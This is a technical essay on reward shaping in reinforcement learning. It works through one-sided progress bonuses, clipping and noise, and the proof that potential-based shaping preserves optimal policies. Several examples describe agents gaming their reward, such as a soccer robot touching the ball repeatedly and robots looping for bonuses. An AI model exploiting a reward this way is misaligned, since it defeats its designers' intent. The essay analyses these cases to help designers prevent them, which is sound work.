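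Parr instead attributes the bicycle failure to an extra reward for balancing. In his version, the accumulated balancing rewards may exceed the reward for arriving, and the agent may go in circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. This could certainly happen, much as the constant bonus kept the corridor robot out of the goal. But Randløv and Alstrøm reported a different fault, and penalizing retreat would not fix the one Parr describes. The designer would have to make the balancing reward small compared with the reward for arriving, which Parr calls tricky in practice.

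### The soccer player that kept touching the ball

Parr's other example is a robot soccer player. Its designers wanted it to score, but a reward for scoring alone would have been very sparse, so they added a reward for getting the ball. It learned to "vibrate" next to the ball, touching it over and over, and never tried to score.

Here the designers rewarded an event that the agent could repeat as often as it liked, rather than a measurement of progress. To compare this with the corridor, let x be 1 while the player has the ball and 0 while it does not. The agent gets a reward for each new touch, when x goes from 0 to 1, and no penalty when x returns to 0, so the reward works like a one-sided bonus on a measurement with only two values.

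A penalty for losing the ball, equal to the reward for gaining it, would remove the incentive to loop. The player would then be penalized for every shot, since shooting means giving up the ball, but the penalty would only cancel the reward it received for getting the ball. LunarLander treats its landing craft's leg contact with the ground this way, and Matarić's foraging robots received a penalty for dropping a puck away from home. Without that penalty, a robot could have kept collecting reward by repeatedly grasping and dropping the same puck.

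Another option is to reward only the first touch in each episode. This limits the total reward for touches, but a player that loses the ball to an opponent then gets no touch reward for winning it back. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that do not have the potential-based form.

### The case for ignoring retreat

Some designers still use one-sided bonuses despite this history. Those who build robot controllers do not usually insist on guarantees. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, an empirical study of a running humanoid robot, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct shaping rewards without policy invariance.

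Ignoring retreat also helps when a robot may need to move away from the goal first to get around an obstacle. If the program penalizes retreat, a robot that has just started learning gets a penalty for the first step of the correct route and may not try that step again for a long time. A one-sided bonus leaves it free to explore in that direction.

The penalty for retreating is temporary, however, because without discounting, the plain difference gives back the full amount when the robot returns. If the robot has to back up from distance 5 to distance 8 to get past a barrier, it still ends up with five units of reward when it reaches the goal. The one-sided bonus gives it eight units, one for each unit of approach, so it rewards the detour and gives more reward for longer detours.

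This can change the choice of route even if the robot never loops. Suppose the robot can get round the barrier by a short route, which backs up to distance 6 and takes 7 steps, or a long one, which backs up to distance 8 and takes 11. With a bonus of 0.1 per unit of approach, γ = 0.99 and a task reward of 1, the long route has the higher return, 1.65 against 1.52. If retreat is also penalized at 0.1 per unit, the short route has the higher return, 1.42 against 1.36.

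A recent reward for a robot arm gives a bonus for approaching the goal but no penalty for retreating, so that the arm can take detours. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated Franka Panda arm to bring its hand within 3 centimetres of a goal. At least one of two pillars always blocked the straight line from the start to the goal. The control policy could not sense the pillars, but they stayed in nearly the same places from episode to episode, so the arm could learn a way round them. The main finding is that a penalty for coming close to a pillar made the arm keep about 48 millimetres clear of the pillars instead of about 10.

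The progress bonus in this reward equals the decrease in distance to the goal, in metres, and is zero when the distance increases. Hao chose this so that the reward would allow for temporary detours away from the goal. At every step, the reward also subtracts 0.05 and the arm's current distance from the goal. Reaching the goal adds 5 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99, and episodes last at most 100 steps.

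This arm cannot gain reward by going back and forth. One step moves the hand by at most 0.05 metres, so the absolute changes in distance over a loop of N steps add up to at most 0.05N. By the proof about loops, the bonus is at most half of that, 0.025N, and the step penalty alone subtracts 0.05N. Every loop therefore has a negative total reward, even before the penalty for distance. If the limit of 0.05 metres applied separately to each of the three axes, a diagonal step could cover 0.087 metres, but the bonus over a loop would still average at most 0.043 per step, which is less than the step penalty.

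The same comparison explains Klassen's bicycle, where the bonus of 3 averages 1.5 per step on a lap, more than the step cost of 1. In the corridor, with γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 0.1 per cell, a step cost of 0.04 is enough to make finishing the better choice in cell 1.

Hao's penalty for jerky movement does not discourage loops, because it measures only changes in the size of the commanded movement. An arm that reverses direction at constant speed incurs no penalty. The penalty for coming near a pillar does not discourage loops in open space, where it is zero. The safeguards against loops are the step penalty, the distance penalty and the reward of 5 for arriving. Near the goal, the weight on the progress bonus would have to rise from 1 to more than 4 before a lap earned more than the step and distance penalties take away. The negative rewards also give the arm no incentive to collide, because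 a collision does not end the episode the way the pit did for the corridor robot.

The results agree with this arithmetic. Hao trained 30 arms with the full reward and 30 without the progress bonus. At the pillar size used in training, the arms with the bonus reached the goal without a collision in 94.3% of episodes, and those without it did so in 93.7%. With the thickest pillars, the figures were 89.4% and 88.3%. The paths showed no sign of extra laps, averaging about 0.57 metres with the bonus and 0.59 metres without it. Some arms failed to reach goals at the far edge of the region. Hao could not establish why, but loops are an unlikely cause because the success rate was similar without the bonus.

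So the bonus was harmless in this task and contributed very little, probably because the distance penalty already guided the arm toward the goal. That penalty also weakens the argument about detours, since an arm that backs away is penalized more at every step until it returns. Hao did not test a version with a separate penalty for retreat, so the experiment cannot show that omitting one helped.

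### Testing the repairs

The simplest fix is to penalise retreat. Stepping away from cell 1 and back now brings −0.1 and then +0.1, which cancel apart from a loss of 0.001 due to discounting. A lap that starts in cell 2 with a step closer gains 0.001, and potential-based shaping uses γ to remove these remainders. But the penalty has to match the bonus for approach. If the penalty is only 0.09 and γ = 0.99, a lap from cell 1 gains 0.009. Endless laps then add up to 0.45 and the robot still finishes, but with γ = 0.999 they add up to 4.95 and it does not. A penalty larger than the bonus rules out loops, but the robot never fully recovers the penalties from a necessary detour, so it will favour routes that avoid retreat even if they are longer.

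A designer who wants no charge at all can pay only for a new closest approach. The program stores the smallest distance m that the robot has reached in the episode, and for a move to distance d' it pays

F = k × max(0, m − d')

A robot that starts in cell 10 can collect 0.1 once for each of the ten cells, for a total of at most 1. A second lap earns nothing because it sets no new record, and a detour is not penalized. The reward is based on the difference between successive values of the record m, which can fall but never rise within an episode. The rewards therefore telescope, and no loop can raise the record so that the robot can lower it again.

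The drawback is that the reward now depends on the past. Moving from cell 5 to cell 4 earns a reward of 0.1 the first time and 0 afterwards, so the cell number alone is no longer enough to predict future rewards. The state must also include the record, meaning the closest the agent has come to the goal, which turns the ten cells outside the goal into 55 combinations of position and record.

If the designer leaves the record out of the state, the greedy Q-learning robot can still get stuck. It steps from cell 10 to cell 9, earns 0.1, then steps back and gives that step an estimate of 0.099, as before. Further laps earn nothing, and the estimates shrink by 1% at each step. But they stay above the estimate of zero for the untried step from cell 9 to cell 8, so the robot keeps moving back and forth between cells 9 and 10.

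With the record in the state, the robot treats cell 10 before and after its first step as different states, so it does not form the false estimate. It then takes 165 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, the same as a robot that moves at random, because nothing guides it back after a step away. But it learns from every new record along the way and walks straight to the goal in the second episode. With the task reward alone, it needed 705 steps to learn the direct route. The plain difference, which penalizes a step away immediately, gets it to the goal in about 30 steps.

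Raising the goal reward can make finishing worth more than looping, but it leaves every loop in place. In the corridor, a goal reward of 5 would be enough with γ = 0.99, while γ = 0.999 would require 50. The designer has to redo this calculation after any change to the discount factor or the bonus. Shrinking the bonus is equivalent. With a task reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the robot finishes if the bonus is below about 0.0205 per cell. Neither change helps a robot that gets caught in a loop before its first success, and neither works at all without discounting.

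Fading the bonus out means multiplying it by a factor that drops to zero during training. At the end only the task reward remains, so the best policy is the right one again. Skinner did something similar with his pigeon, which soon stopped getting food for just looking at the ball. But the robot can learn to loop before the bonus is gone. If the bonus starts at 0.1 and falls at a steady rate, it stays above 0.0205 for the first four fifths of the fading period, and during that time looping is the best policy in cell 1.

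The robot's recovery depends on whether it has already reached the goal. Suppose it has, and that it estimates a value of 1.1 for entering the goal from cell 1 and 4.975 for looping. If the bonus then disappears and the learning rate is 1, each step round the loop lowers the estimates there by 1%. After about 150 steps, the estimate for looping drops below 1.1 and the robot enters the goal. If the robot has never reached the goal, its only alternatives to the loop are untried actions with estimates of zero, and it needs a random action to get out. Fading the bonus can therefore stop the looping in a robot that has already reached the goal, but the bonus was meant to get the robot there in the first place.

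### Loops that come back through clipping and noise

A program can compute the plain difference correctly and still reward loops if it then clips the rewards, which means cutting off values beyond a fixed limit. Programmers often do this to protect the learner from very large corrections. Clipping all negative values to zero turns the plain difference into a one-sided bonus.

Clipping can do similar damage even when the limits are equal on both sides. Suppose the corridor slopes, so the robot climbs towards the goal one cell per step but can roll back five cells in a single step. It gets +1 for each cell it moves closer and −1 for each cell it moves away, and the reward for each step is clipped to between −1 and +1. Climbing five cells earns +5, but rolling back gives −1 instead of −5, so each lap earns a net reward of 4. The same limits would do no harm on a level floor, where every step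 covers one cell.

The designer can avoid this by clipping the reading before the program takes the difference. Each place still has a single reading, so the changes over a loop add up to zero. A light sensor that saturates clips its reading automatically.

A filter that ignores small changes has the same weakness as clipping. If the program treats every change below half a cell as noise, a robot that can vary its stride may take one full step forward, collect the reward, and then move back in tenths of a cell without being penalized.

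Sensor noise largely cancels out in the plain difference, but a one-sided bonus counts only the rises, so it rewards the robot for standing still. If each reading has a normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ, the bonus counts an average rise of σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, per step for a motionless robot. For the light sensor with σ = 0.01, that is 0.0056, more than twice the true increase in brightness from cell 10 to cell 9. Over 100 readings, the motionless robot collects about 0.56k, while the true increase over the whole walk from cell 10 to cell 1 would earn it 0.99k. Rewarding only new record brightness reduces the motionless robot's total to about 0.025k, because the highest of 100 such readings exceeds the first by about 2.5σ on average.

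A program can also miss a retreat when the sensor loses its signal. Suppose a robot has a light sensor on its front that converts brightness into distance. It drives from cell 5 to cell 2 facing the lamp, and the program rewards it for approaching by three cells. Then it turns round, loses sight of the lamp, drives back to cell 5 and turns to face the lamp again. If the program clears its stored reading whenever the signal disappears, it has nothing to compare the new reading with, so it gives no penalty and the robot can earn the same reward again. If the program keeps the last valid reading instead, it penalizes the robot for all three cells as soon as the lamp comes back into view.

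## The potential-based form and the proof that it is neutral

With discounting, the plain difference can leave a small remainder on a loop. Ng and colleagues removed the remainder by building the discount factor into the shaping reward. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which attaches a number to every state, and for a move from state s to state s' pays

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Their theorem is that adding this F to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance. Under some conditions on discounting and how episodes end, it holds for every potential, task reward and set of transition probabilities. The potential does not have to point towards the goal, and even one that assigned a random number to each state would leave the optimal policies the same.

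In the corridor, an obvious choice is Φ = −d, which is 0 at the goal and −10 at the far wall. With γ = 0.9, it gives the following rewards:

| Move | Plain difference | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|
| from cell 2 to cell 1 | +1 | +1.1 |
| from cell 1 into the goal | +1 | +1.0 |
| staying in cell 2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| from cell 2 to cell 3 | −1 | −0.7 |
| from cell 3 to cell 2 | +1 | +1.2 |

The 0.2 reward for standing still doesn't make standing still better than walking to the goal. A robot that stands still for ever gets a return of 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. A robot that walks straight to the goal gets the same return from shaping, 1.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 2, plus the task reward.

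### Adding up the rewards along a route

That these two totals agree is no accident. Suppose the robot passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Multiplying out the brackets gives

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

As with the plain difference, the terms in between cancel, and the sum telescopes to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

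The first of these two terms also disappears. If the robot never reaches the goal, γⁿ shrinks to zero as n grows, so the term vanishes as long as the potential is bounded. If the robot reaches the goal, the term is zero because the goal has a potential of 0. Either way, the robot collects exactly −Φ(s₀) in shaping reward. It can't change this amount because the amount depends only on where it started.

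From cell 2, the amount is 2 whatever the robot does:

| Behaviour from cell 2 | Task reward | Shaping reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight to the goal | 0.9 | 2 | 2.9 |
| one step away, then to the goal | 0.729 | 2 | 2.729 |
| stepping between cells 2 and 3 for ever | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| staying in cell 2 for ever | 0 | 2 | 2 |

For example, the shaping rewards on the route that includes one step away from the goal are −0.7, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and their discounted sum is −0.7 + 1.08 + 0.891 + 0.729 = 2. The direct route is better by 0.171, with or without the shaping reward.

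If the robot's moves sometimes fail, or if it picks its actions partly by chance, a policy can lead to many different routes. All of them have the same shaping total, so the average over them does too. Write Vπ(s) for the value of state s under a policy π, and V'π(s) for its value when the robot also receives F. Then for every policy,

V'π(s) = Vπ(s) − Φ(s)

In any given state, the shaping reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the policy that had the highest value still has it. This completes the first proof, which *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) uses to introduce the subject.

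The result also covers the loops that a one-sided bonus encourages. With Φ = −d, a robot in cell 1 that steps away and back gains −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.19. But finishing from cell 1 returns 2 (1 for the task and 1 in shaping reward), and after a two-step delay this is worth only 1.62. The robot that takes the loop therefore gets 0.19 + 1.62 = 1.81, which is 0.19 less than if it had finished at once. A robot that receives only the task reward loses the same amount from a two-step delay.

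### The same result from the Bellman equation

Ng and colleagues work with action values instead. Their argument starts from the Bellman equation for the original problem,

Q(s, a) = expected value of [R + γ max Q(s', a')]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s') and take it away again, which changes nothing:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

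The potential Φ(s') can go inside the maximum because it is the same number for every action a'. Now γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is F, and the expression Q − Φ appears on both sides. Calling it Q' turns the equation into

Q'(s, a) = expected value of [R + F + γ max Q'(s', a')]

This is the Bellman equation for the problem with the shaping reward. For γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so Q' = Q − Φ must give the optimal action values for the new problem. Taking the maximum over actions in each state gives V' = V − Φ. The same identities hold for a policy that is not optimal. The proof replaces the maximum with the average over the actions that the policy takes next, and the rest of the algebra is the same.

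Every action value in a given state therefore changes by the same amount. In cell 3, Φ = −d raises the value of moving closer from 0.81 to 3.81, of staying from 0.729 to 3.729, and of moving away from 0.656 to 3.656. Moving closer earns 1.2 immediately and leaves the robot in cell 2, where the best return is 2.9, so its value is 1.2 + 0.9 × 2.9 = 3.81.

The immediate rewards in cell 3 are much further apart than these values: 1.2 for moving closer, 0.3 for staying and −0.6 for moving away. Moving away immediately earns the robot 1.8 less than moving closer, but leaves it with more shaping reward to collect later, so over the whole future only the original difference of 0.154 remains.

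A potential that increases with distance from the goal is a harder test of neutrality. With Φ = +d, the robot in cell 3 gets +0.6 for moving away, −0.3 for staying and −1.2 for moving closer, so the immediate rewards favor moving away. The action values, in the same order, are −2.344, −2.271 and −2.19, so moving closer is still best. A robot that moves away collects small bonuses at first, but it either loses them on the way back or stays away and never gets the task reward.

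The proof holds only if Φ depends on the state alone. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed letting the potential depend on the action as well, so that a designer can recommend particular actions in particular states. The same cancellation then gives Q' = Q − Φ(s, a), but the amount subtracted now differs between actions. The action with the highest Q' may therefore not be the best, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions.

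### Policies that fall short of the best

The equation V' = V − Φ holds for every policy, not just optimal ones, which matters because training rarely produces a perfect policy. If a policy's expected return is 0.05 below the best possible with the shaping reward, it is also exactly 0.05 below the best possible without it. A nearly optimal policy for the shaped problem is therefore nearly optimal for the real one.

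Shaping preserves the differences between policies' expected returns but not their ratios. From cell 10, a robot that moves at random has an expected task return of about 0.006, while the best policy gets 0.387. With Φ = −d, shaping adds 10 to both, giving 10.006 and 10.387. The random robot's return rises from less than 2% of the best possible return to 96%. Someone who watched only the shaped return during training could easily think that the robot had almost nothing left to learn, so the task reward is worth recording separately.

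Jenner and colleagues prove that a shaping reward F which preserves the best policies in every possible world also preserves the whole ranking of policies by expected return. They show that this is equivalent to every policy being optimal for an agent that receives only F, which I find the most intuitive way to think about neutrality.

 In cell 2 with Φ = −d, such an agent collects 2 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn.

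### Bonuses that lack this form

The converse of the theorem also holds, so no other kind of added reward is safe in every world. *Inverse RL*, a set of course notes, states that if F is not potential-based, then for some transition probabilities and some task reward, no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it.

The designer fixes F, a formula that gives a number for every conceivable move, before the world is chosen. A world specifies which moves are possible, how likely they are and what the task reward is. If F is not potential-based, there is always a world in which adding F changes the best policy. This result does not establish whether F would also change the best policy in other worlds.

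Jenner and colleagues' proof shows how the opponent can respond. Suppose first that F gives different rewards for two actions that make the same move, such as rolling into the next cell forwards or backwards. The opponent makes both actions succeed every time and sets the task reward to zero. All policies are then equally good without F, but a policy that uses the action with the lower reward is no longer optimal once F is added, so F has changed the set of optimal policies.

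Now suppose that F depends only on the two states, s and s'. If all endless routes from the same state collected the same discounted total of F, then F would be potential-based after all. To see this, let Φ(s) be minus the total from s. A route that begins with a move to s' collects F on that move and γ times the total from s' afterwards, so

−Φ(s) = F − γΦ(s')

and rearranging gives F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s). If F is not potential-based, there must therefore be two routes that start in the same state and collect different totals. The opponent gives the robot actions that follow each route without fail, and again sets the task reward to zero. Both routes are optimal without F, but only the one with the higher total can be optimal with it.

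So far, F has only ruled out some policies that were as good as the rest. To make the robot choose wrongly, the opponent adds a small task reward for an action that F has made inferior. That action is now the right one because it is the only source of task reward. If the reward is small enough, though, F still outweighs it.

Whether the one-sided bonus of 0.1 per cell does harm depends on the task reward and the available moves. In the usual corridor, with γ = 0.9 and a task reward of 1, it does no harm, because looping forever from cell 1 returns only 0.47, while finishing returns 1.1. If the task reward is lowered to 0.3, finishing returns only 0.4 and the robot loops. The robot also loops if the task reward stays at 1 but a shortcut lets it move between cells 1 and 10 in a single step. It then earns 0.9 on every second step, for a return of about 4.26, and never enters the goal. With the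 potential Φ = −d, the same shortcut is harmless, because going back and forth through it returns 1 and finishing returns 2.

A designer who knows the world can therefore use a bonus of another form after checking it, as with the progress bonus on Hao's robot arm. The potential-based form needs no such check, and it stays safe when the task reward or the robot's surroundings change.

### Designers who know part of the world

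Most designers know more about the problem than the converse assumes. Someone who builds a corridor robot knows that it cannot jump from cell 1 to cell 10, even if they do not know how often its wheels slip. Ng and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that other kinds of shaping reward can lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the problem.

Jenner and colleagues ask how much such knowledge helps. They give the designer a list of the moves that might be possible. The opponent can choose the probabilities and remove moves from the list, for instance by putting up walls, but cannot add any. The task reward is still unspecified. They show that the knowledge usually doesn't help. For γ below 1 and bounded rewards, potential-based shaping is still the only kind that is safe in all the remaining worlds, provided the list meets one condition. Whenever two different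 states can follow a state, two different actions must be able to lead to them, so that the robot controls where it goes in at least one of the possible worlds.

The corridor meets this condition. Ruling out the shortcut removes one of the opponent's two methods, but lowering the task reward to 0.3 still works. For an exception, suppose every episode starts with a coin toss that the robot can neither influence nor avoid, and everything that follows is the same for heads and tails. A bonus for heads is then not potential-based, but it cannot change any decision.

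Knowing the task reward as well makes a bigger difference. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) characterise all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies, and potential-based shaping is only part of that set. In a fully known corridor, for example, any bonus is harmless if moving closer to the goal remains the best action in every cell.

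In the reverse problem, a program watches an expert and tries to work out what reward the expert is pursuing. Policy invariance makes this harder. A robot that has learned perfectly from the task reward and one that has learned perfectly from the task reward plus F walk down the corridor in the same way, so the program can't tell from watching which reward a robot learned from. If the program only needs the reward to train another robot for the same corridor, either reward will work.

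### Potentials and gradients

The word "potential" comes from physics. The work you do against gravity when you carry a box upstairs depends on the difference in height between the two floors, not on which staircase you take. Physicists call such a force conservative and calculate it from the gradient of a potential, which is how steeply the potential changes from place to place. Jenner and colleagues formalize this analogy by treating γΦ(s') − Φ(s) as the gradient of Φ along a move, and the return, which sums the rewards along a path, as the counterpart of work.

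With discounting, the shaping total on a finite route of n steps is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), so it depends on the number of steps as well as on the two end states. Only routes of equal length between the same two states are sure to have equal totals.

This gives a practical test. In physics, a force that pushes an object round in a circle has no potential, and a quantity called the curl detects this. Jenner and colleagues' version of the curl compares two routes of two steps each that start in the same state and meet again at the end. If their discounted totals differ, the reward is not potential-based. In the corridor, there are three ways to leave cell 2 and be back after two steps, counting staying put as a move:

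| Two steps from cell 2 | One-sided bonus of 0.1 | Plain difference | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| away, closer | 0.09 | −0.10 | 0.38 |
| closer, away | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.38 |

Only the potential-based reward passes, though the plain difference would too if γ were 1. To prove that a reward is potential-based, a designer would have to check all such pairs of routes. The proof works if any two moves out of the same state can lead to a common state one step later.

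The test also detects the fault in the constant bonus c that kept the corridor robot out of the goal. Away from the goal, two steps earn c + 0.9c = 1.9c on every route, so the routes don't differ. But a robot in cell 1 earns only c if it enters the goal immediately, which ends the episode, and 1.9c if it waits one step first. If the task never ended, every route would collect 10c and the constant bonus would be potential-based, since a potential of −10c in every state gives 0.9 × (−10c) + 10c = c.

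### Policies that use chance

The original theorem is about policies that always choose the same action in the same state. A fully observed MDP always has an optimal policy of this kind, but such a policy can be a poor choice for a robot that cannot tell some of its states apart.

Suppose a goal lies between two cells that look the same, with a wall behind each cell. The robot starts in either cell with equal probability and can go left or right. If it always goes right, it reaches the goal at once from the left cell and never from the right one, for an average return of 0.5. The best it can do without memory is to choose its direction by a coin toss at each step, which eventually gets it to the goal from either cell and gives a return of about 0.91 with γ = 0.9.

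*Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) proves that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies of this sort too. The proof uses the telescoping argument, which makes no assumption about how the robot picks its actions. With a potential of −1 in both cells and 0 at the goal, the two returns rise to 1.5 and 1.91. In general, shaping subtracts the average potential of the starting states from every policy's average return. The ranking therefore stays the same within any limited set of policies, such as those a small neural network can represent, even if the set excludes the best policy overall.

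Some learning methods keep a policy random so that the robot continues to explore. A common rule is to pick each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where a larger β makes the robot more likely to take the best action. With β = 10 and the optimal action values, the robot in cell 3 moves closer 60% of the time, stays 27% of the time and moves away 13% of the time. Subtracting Φ(s) from every value multiplies all three exponentials by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. Xiao and colleagues also cover soft Q-learning, which rewards the agent both for doing the task and for keeping its policy random.

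### The best policy and the way to it

In cell 3, Φ = −d and Φ = +d lead to the same ranking of the three moves once the robot has learned their long-run values. But a robot that has learned only the immediate rewards moves closer to the goal under Φ = −d and away from it under Φ = +d. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same. That limit applies only if the robot trains for long enough. If it trains for only a hundred episodes, a bad potential can leave it with a worse policy than it would have learned from the task reward alone.

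Even a potential that increases toward the goal can cause problems if it is large. In cell 10, moving closer has a value of 0.387 and staying has a value of 0.349, a difference of about 0.039. With Φ = −d, these values become 10.387 and 10.349. A table can store them exactly, but a neural network only approximates them. An error of 1% is about 0.004 on the original values and 0.1 on the shaped ones, which is enough to reverse the order of the two actions. A potential a hundred times smaller, Φ = −d/100, has the same guarantee and adds only 0.1 to the values in cell 10.

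## Conditions of the guarantee: discounting, episode endings and changing potentials

The telescoping proof requires every potential along the route to cancel and the last term of the sum, γⁿΦ(sₙ), to vanish. A small programming mistake can prevent either. The shaping reward then looks almost the same at every step, but the best policy may change.

### The missing discount factor

The plain difference leaves out γ. Adding γΦ(s') to it and subtracting the same amount gives

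Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s')

The plain difference Φ(s') − Φ(s) is the sum of a potential-based shaping term, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), and a reward for the level of the potential, (1 − γ)Φ(s'). If terminal states have a potential of 0, the shaping term does not affect which policy is best, so the plain difference changes the best policy exactly as the level reward alone would.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork where Φ = 0, and γ is 0.9. One step to the left is a false light, a bright window with Φ = 2. The goal is five steps to the right, and Φ is 0 all the way there. With the plain difference, the robot gets 2 for stepping to the light and nothing for staying there. With potential-based shaping, it gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for the step and then 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 for every further step at the light. If the robot stays there forever, those penalties, discounted back to the fork, add up to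 −1.8 and cancel the reward for the first step.

| Behaviour from the fork | Return with the plain difference | Return with potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| straight to the goal | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| to the light and back, then to the goal | 0.731 | 0.531 |
| to the light, then staying there | 2 | 0 |

With the plain difference, the best policy is to stay at the light forever. Even if the robot could not stay there, it would visit the light on its way to the goal, because it gains 2 when it arrives and the penalty for leaving one step later is discounted to 1.8.

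Raising γ does not solve the problem. With γ = 0.99, the reward for staying at the light falls from 0.2 to 0.02 per step, but later steps count for more, so the discounted total is still 2.

In the corridor, by contrast, the missing γ does no harm. With Φ = −d, the leftover level reward is a penalty of 0.1 for each cell of distance, as Keramati and Gutkin found for drives. The goal has the highest potential of any cell, so there is nowhere better for the robot to stop. The same is true of the Habitat navigation reward, which also leaves out γ. (If Φ is based on straight-line distance, the penalty can still make the robot choose a slower route that keeps closer to the goal.)

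Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same conclusion by counting how often a policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less. Apart from the starting state, a state's count is γ times the count of the moves that lead into it, because the visit comes one step after the move. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ for each move into a state and subtracts Φ for each visit, so the two totals cancel for every policy. Without the γ they don't cancel, and a designer who wanted a neutral bonus would have to tailor it to the transition probabilities.

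If γ is 1, the two formulas are identical, so the plain difference is safe, but only if episodes end properly. Otherwise, a robot that stays at the false light keeps its reward of 2, while the goal brings only 1. Grześ assumes that an undiscounted task either has a limited number of steps or has a goal that the agent can always reach and a negative reward everywhere else. With a negative reward at each step, the penalties for staying at the light eventually add up to more than 2. If there is a step limit instead, the program has to subtract the 2 when time runs out.

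The γ in the shaping reward also has to be the learner's discount factor, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012) note in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. Suppose a designer raises the learner's γ from 0.9 to 0.99 but leaves it at 0.9 in the shaping code. The leftover is now −0.09Φ(s'), which is nine times as large as the leftover from the plain difference and has the opposite sign. With Φ = −d, this rewards the corridor robot for being far from the goal. The robot gets a reward of 1 per step for standing at the far wall, for a return of 100, while walking to the goal gives a return of about 14.9.

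Some learners choose actions that last several steps, such as Matarić's ready-made behaviours for going home or wandering. If an action lasts k steps, the learner discounts what follows by γᵏ. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, 2013) shows that the shaping reward must then be γᵏΦ(s') − Φ(s). For a five-step drive from cell 10 to cell 5, with γ = 0.9, this gives 10 − 0.59 × 5 = 7.05, the same discounted total as five separate moves. With a single γ, the drive would give only 5.5, and the robot would have a reason to prefer the separate moves.

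### The reward for standing still

Potential-based shaping can also be split the other way round, as in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026), the paper behind the MiniGrid trial of the one-sided bonus:

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s')

The bracket measures progress. The other part is a per-step term that depends only on where the agent is after the step. This term is a small bonus when the potential is negative, which is why the robot earned 0.2 for standing still in cell 2 with Φ = −d. When the potential is positive, the term is a penalty, so with Φ = 10 − d the robot loses 0.8 for each step it stands still in cell 2.

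The per-step term doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make training logs misleading. Many programs plot the undiscounted sum of rewards in each episode. With γ = 0.9 and Φ = −d, a robot that stands at the far wall for 50 steps gets a total of 50, while one that walks straight to the goal gets 15.5, including the task reward, so the robot that fails appears to do about three times as well. With discounting, the totals are about 9.9 for the robot that stands still and 10.4 for the one that reaches the goal.

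In the MiniGrid tasks, γ was 0.99, the potential was −1 at the start and an episode lasted at most 324 steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that the per-step term adds up to 3.24 for an agent that stays at its starting distance until time runs out. In a successful episode of 20 steps, it adds up to about 0.1.

### Potentials at the end of an episode

If an episode ends in state s_N after N steps, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards includes the term γᴺΦ(s_N). The agent can often change this term by influencing where and when the episode ends, so Grześ requires the potential to be zero in every terminal state.

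Suppose a robot starts in a state with Φ = 0, and γ is 0.9. One step away is a trap with Φ = 3.5, perhaps a stairwell brightly lit by the lamp at the goal. The goal is five steps away and has Φ = 4. Falling into the trap gives a return of 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15. Reaching the goal gives 0.656 for the task and 0.59 × 4 = 2.362 for the final potential, a total of 3.018, so the best policy is to fall into the trap. If both terminal states have a potential of zero, the return is 0 for the trap and 0.656 for the goal.

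The false light didn't cause this problem under potential-based shaping because small penalties gradually cancelled the robot's bonus. Ending the episode stops these penalties, so a terminal state's potential has the same effect as an extra task reward of γΦ for entering that state.

The extra reward can also be negative, which may keep a robot away from its goal. Suppose the lamp is two cells behind the goal and Φ is minus the distance to the lamp. The goal then has Φ = −2 and cell 1 has Φ = −3. Entering the goal from cell 1 returns 1 − 0.9 × 2 + 3 = 2.2, but staying in cell 1 forever returns 3. If the goal's potential is set to 0 instead, entering returns 4, so the robot finishes.

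In Grześ's example, a state with Φ = 0 has two exits. One leads to a terminal state with no task reward and a potential of 1,000, and the other to a terminal state with a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent picks the wrong exit whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1), which includes practically every discount factor in use.

Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step. He now rejects this because the agent would keep the potential of the state before the ending. If the cells in front of the trap and the goal both have Φ = 4, a robot that falls into the trap on its second step keeps 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. This is more than the 0.656 × 4 + 0.656 = 3.28 it would get by entering the goal on its fifth step.

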